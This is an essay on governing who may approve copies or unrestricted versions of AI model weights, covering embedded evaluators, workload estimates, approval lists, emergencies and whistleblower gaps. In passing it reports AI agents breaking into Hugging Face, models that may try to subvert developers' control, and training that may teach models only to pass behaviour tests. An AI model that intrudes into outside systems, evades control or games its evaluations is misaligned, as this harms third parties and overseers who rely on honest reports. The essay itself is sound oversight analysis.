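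On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. The company could still show the full version to keyholders who had signed a confidentiality agreement and had no ties to a competitor, because this reason wouldn't apply to them.

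OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's tests of how its models behave. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, whose tools examine the inside of a model, will help to monitor and debug training.

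All four organisations will study how models behave, but a request for weights is mostly about how people behave. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That check is the closest to what a keyholder would need from them.

The rules on talking to staff would also get in the way. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, explains that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A critic of the programme told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it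 or Apollo establishes it independently, although it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In the invented case, the useful witness might be a technician who knows that a contractor runs the site but hasn't been approved in advance.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. These are fair points about a pilot, but the pilots with Apollo and Transluce will end after a set period, and keyholders need a source they can consult whenever a request arrives. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reports concern about this among experts.

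The third September promise came from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed on 29 September. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to test them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the auditors' reports. An auditor who tests controls could also test a keyholder scheme. But National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord is voluntary, names no auditors, sets no detailed standards for what they must test, and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of its response to the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

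As of November 2026, embedded evaluators could help keyholders with test results and little else. A clause in their contracts could allow them to answer keyholders' questions about a pending request and to see the contracts and access logs it involves.

### Who answers the technical questions

Few keyholders could answer every question in the invented request themselves. An engineer would have to confirm that the file is the version on the form and decide whether the agency's tests could run on the developer's servers. A security specialist would have to examine the administrator accounts, the site's network connections and how the key would be withdrawn. A lawyer would have to read the contract and check whether it binds the contractor's staff. If the agency claimed a legal right to the model, the lawyer would also have to obtain the order itself, which the Clipper chip's escrow agents never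 had to do.

The employees who know the company's systems are best placed to tell the keyholders whether a copy of the weights is necessary, but they work for the chief executive, and an engineer who says it is unnecessary is contradicting the boss. In the invented case, two senior employees had already signed. Outside consultants are freer to disagree but may need days to learn how the systems work.

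A reasonable compromise is for the keyholders to employ a few people, such as an engineer, a security specialist and a lawyer, who know the company's systems and may question any employee. The company would pay for them in advance so that it couldn't cut their budget after a refusal. These staff should also meet Anthropic's criteria for its evaluators, by having no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally.

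Independent people with the right skills are scarce. Thezvi relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An expert who might receive an offer from an AI company has a reason to stay on good terms with it. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and the keyholders' staff would need similar rules.

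No expert could answer some of the questions a request might raise. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on tests of their models' behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on the tests. If the keyholders had to establish that the unrestricted model was safe, they might never finish. But most of the invented request depends on questions with definite answers, such as who holds the administrator accounts.

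### How many hours it takes

A company that consults keyholders only when a copy leaves its systems might send them twenty requests a year. If it also consults them about versions without safeguards, unmonitored use and access for outside testers, the total could be far higher. Suppose it is 40 requests a week, each needing three approvals:

| Work | Total hours a week | Hours for each of five keyholders |
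|---|---|---|
| Judge all 40 requests, at 90 minutes a review | 40 × 3 × 1.5 = 180 | 36 |
| Judge only the two exceptional requests, at six hours a review | 2 × 3 × 6 = 36 | 7.2 |
| Check the procedure for the other 38, at ten minutes each | 38 × 3 × ⅙ = 19 | 3.8 |

Judging every request would be a full-time job, and keyholders who also had other work would probably start skimming, as many of Utah's judges did. If they judged only the two exceptions and checked only the procedure for the rest, each keyholder would work about 11 hours a week and could spend four times as long on each request that needs thought. These numbers are illustrative, but keyholders would save a lot of time at any company whose requests are mostly routine.

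In the invented case, each of the three keyholders would need six hours for the review, but the chief executive allowed only four. Dividing the work into the contract, the site and the test results would cut it to about two hours each. But each keyholder would then rely on the others for two-thirds of the review, and one person's mistake would mislead all three. They would do better to ask first why the decision can't wait until Thursday, which the call to the agency would settle in a few minutes.

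A review of many records takes much longer. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate. The researchers first had two days on site and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, or lacked key details. Keyholders with an afternoon to review three months of access logs would face the same problem. They would do better to ask a narrow question whose answer a person can verify, such as who has used the site's administrator accounts since Friday.

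The company must also be able to reach the keyholders. If each of the five is available 70 per cent of the time, at least three will be available at once about 84 per cent of the time. Roughly one request in six could not be decided quickly, however urgent it was. If a rota raised each person's availability to 90 per cent, at least three would be available 99 per cent of the time.

### A list for routine requests and judgment for the rest

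The arithmetic favours a mixed design, in which keyholders check listed requests and judge everything else. It could work like this:

1. The company and the keyholders agree a list of routine requests. Each entry names a model, a version, a destination and a period, and expires after, say, 90 days.
2. Software compares each new request with the list, using the data that the keyholders will sign and ignoring the requester's description.
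3. If the request matches an entry exactly, the keyholders check the procedure and must approve if it is complete.
4. If it doesn't match, or if any of the events in the keyholders' contract has occurred, they judge it. The time for their review starts when they have all the documents they asked for.
5. Any keyholder can move a request from the first group to the second by giving a written reason.

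An executive who wants to avoid judgment under this design can get the request onto the list. The chief executive in the invented case did this, perhaps innocently, by having the site approved on Friday and sending the request on Tuesday. The addition deserved more scrutiny than anything that came after it, but no keyholder saw it. So every change to the list has to count as an exception, and a new entry should take effect only after a waiting period. In this case, a seven-day wait would have given somebody enough time to ask who ran the building.

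If the list of routine requests includes an entry as broad as "work for government customers", the chief executive can describe almost any request that way and avoid the keyholders' judgment. A company could also split a request into steps that each match an entry. It might copy a model with its safeguards to a contractor's site, then ask a week later for "maintenance access" to retrain it there. Together, these steps would put an unrestricted model on the contractor's machines. The software can flag requests that involve the same model or site as a recent one, and a keyholder can then move the second request to the group that needs judgment.

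If the keyholders used this power to reclassify one in ten of the 38 routine requests, or about four a week, each keyholder's workload would rise from 11 hours to about 25. That would give the company a good reason to write better entries and the keyholders a good reason to accept them. The keyholders should also choose a few approved routine requests at random each month and examine them fully. An executive who had disguised an exception as routine would then risk discovery, although the copy would already exist.

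### Emergencies and unanswered requests

If intruders are inside the developer's network, the security team may want to move the weights before anyone copies them, and nobody can spend six hours on that decision. The company can make it in advance by preparing a vault at another site and putting it on the list. Staff can then send the encrypted file there with the approval of one on-call keyholder, while the decryption key stays under the usual threshold. The security team can also disconnect servers from the network without asking any keyholder, since that only removes access.

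Neither measure lets an executive use the model, so a false alarm would gain them nothing. The drawback is for the company's customers, because servers can't run a model they can't decrypt. A service that had to move in an emergency might be down until enough keyholders approved the new site. A developer that can't accept this should have a second site running and approved beforehand.

The chief executive's request in the example is urgent in a different sense, because nothing happens to the weights if the keyholders miss the deadline. If three of them don't answer by six, the request should lapse and the company can submit it again. Approval by default would reward anyone who could stop the keyholders from answering, for instance by sending a request during a holiday or a long flight. Letting requests lapse gives silent keyholders too much power, so the contract needs a remedy. The other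 keyholders, rather than the chief executive, could replace anyone who repeatedly failed to reply.

### Whom the whistleblower laws cover

A keyholder who refuses a request may lose the position, a fee or a friend, and may be sued. The terms described in the previous section limit liability and pay legal costs. Whistleblower laws protect against retaliation, but lawmakers wrote them mainly for people who report wrongdoing.

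| Law | Who has protection | What they have to do | Outside keyholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Disclose a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate | Not covered |
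| New York's general labour law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Report something they reasonably believe is illegal or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or refuse to take part in it | Perhaps, if they are individual contractors |
| The EU's whistleblower directive, which the AI Act applies to breaches of the Act | Workers, the self-employed, shareholders, board members and volunteers, among others | Report a breach through the proper channels | Probably covered when they report a breach |

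California law matters most, because Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in the state. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who are responsible for assessing risk. An employee appointed to judge requests for weights probably has that responsibility, but one who only checks signatures might not, so the choice of role could decide whether the law applies. The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A keyholder who refused because a contractor held the administrator accounts would have trouble showing a risk that large. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who refuse to do something illegal, but the invented request probably breaks no law.

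New York's law best fits a keyholder's work because it covers refusals and individual contractors. The state's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53 in most other respects, leaves whistleblower protection to that general law. The European directive covers many more kinds of people, but it protects reports and doesn't mention keyholders who simply decline to approve a request. A keyholder in Germany might also find it hard to enforce against a company in California.

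Keyholders also need to question employees, but under SB 53 an outside keyholder isn't among the people to whom an employee can safely disclose a danger. OpenAI fired three safety employees in the autumn of 2026, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during outside work on safety, according to thezvi, who takes no position on whether the firings were justified. NPR reported that one of them had been the company's technical contact for two of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Other employees may now hesitate to answer an outsider's questions.

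Until lawmakers close these gaps, companies have to close them by contract. The contract could give each keyholder a fixed term that a refusal can't shorten, and the right to take a concern to a named regulator despite any confidentiality clause. The company could promise its employees that answering a keyholder's questions is part of their job. US trade secret law already protects individuals who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. That protection doesn't cover concerns about lawful conduct, which many refusals would involve.

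### Three objections

Critics could fairly object that the scheme takes power from one unaccountable person and gives it to five, since three keyholders could hold up a contract to extract a concession or help a competitor. But the keyholders can only keep the weights where they are. They can't use, change or send them. The company can limit their power further by requiring written reasons for a refusal and allowing an appeal to an independent committee of the board, like the one that the accord's signatories promised to designate. If the committee could overrule a refusal after two weeks, a dishonest group of three could still delay a request by two weeks and force a second examination, but couldn't block it permanently. The appeal is worth having only if the chief executive can't replace the committee, which is hard to guarantee, as the case of OpenAI's board in 2023 shows.

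The complaint that nobody agrees on what "legitimate" means is harder to answer. American judges couldn't agree on how certain "probable cause" requires them to be, even with centuries of rulings to guide them. Requests for weights raise political questions that are at least as difficult, such as which governments should have a model that can find flaws in other countries' power grids. Five people appointed by a company have no mandate to rank the world's governments.

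Keyholders can usually decide on a request by asking questions that evidence can help answer. Is the stated purpose the real one? Did the people who approved the request know the important facts? Who could copy the weights afterwards? Would something less than a copy serve the purpose? In the invented case, the keyholders could refuse because of the answers without having any opinion of the agency. But if the board understood everything and wanted to help a government spy on its political opponents, the request could pass all four questions. A company can add a short list of purposes that keyholders must always refuse, and Forethought's work on seizures of power suggests some entries. People will disagree about cases near the edge of any such list, as they do about most laws.

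Security staff are most likely to object to the delay. If hackers were attacking a country's hospitals and its cyber defence agency needed an unrestricted model that afternoon, six hours of review could do real harm. Most agencies could start within minutes, because supervised access to the developer's own servers would be a listed request. The decision is harder when an agency's network has no connection to the outside world, so it needs its own copy. Keyholders would have to weigh the harm from waiting against the harm if the copy escaped, using incomplete information, and they would sometimes get it wrong. The company can make such cases rare by asking its government customers in advance which of them might need a copy in a crisis, and having the keyholders examine those sites before one happens.
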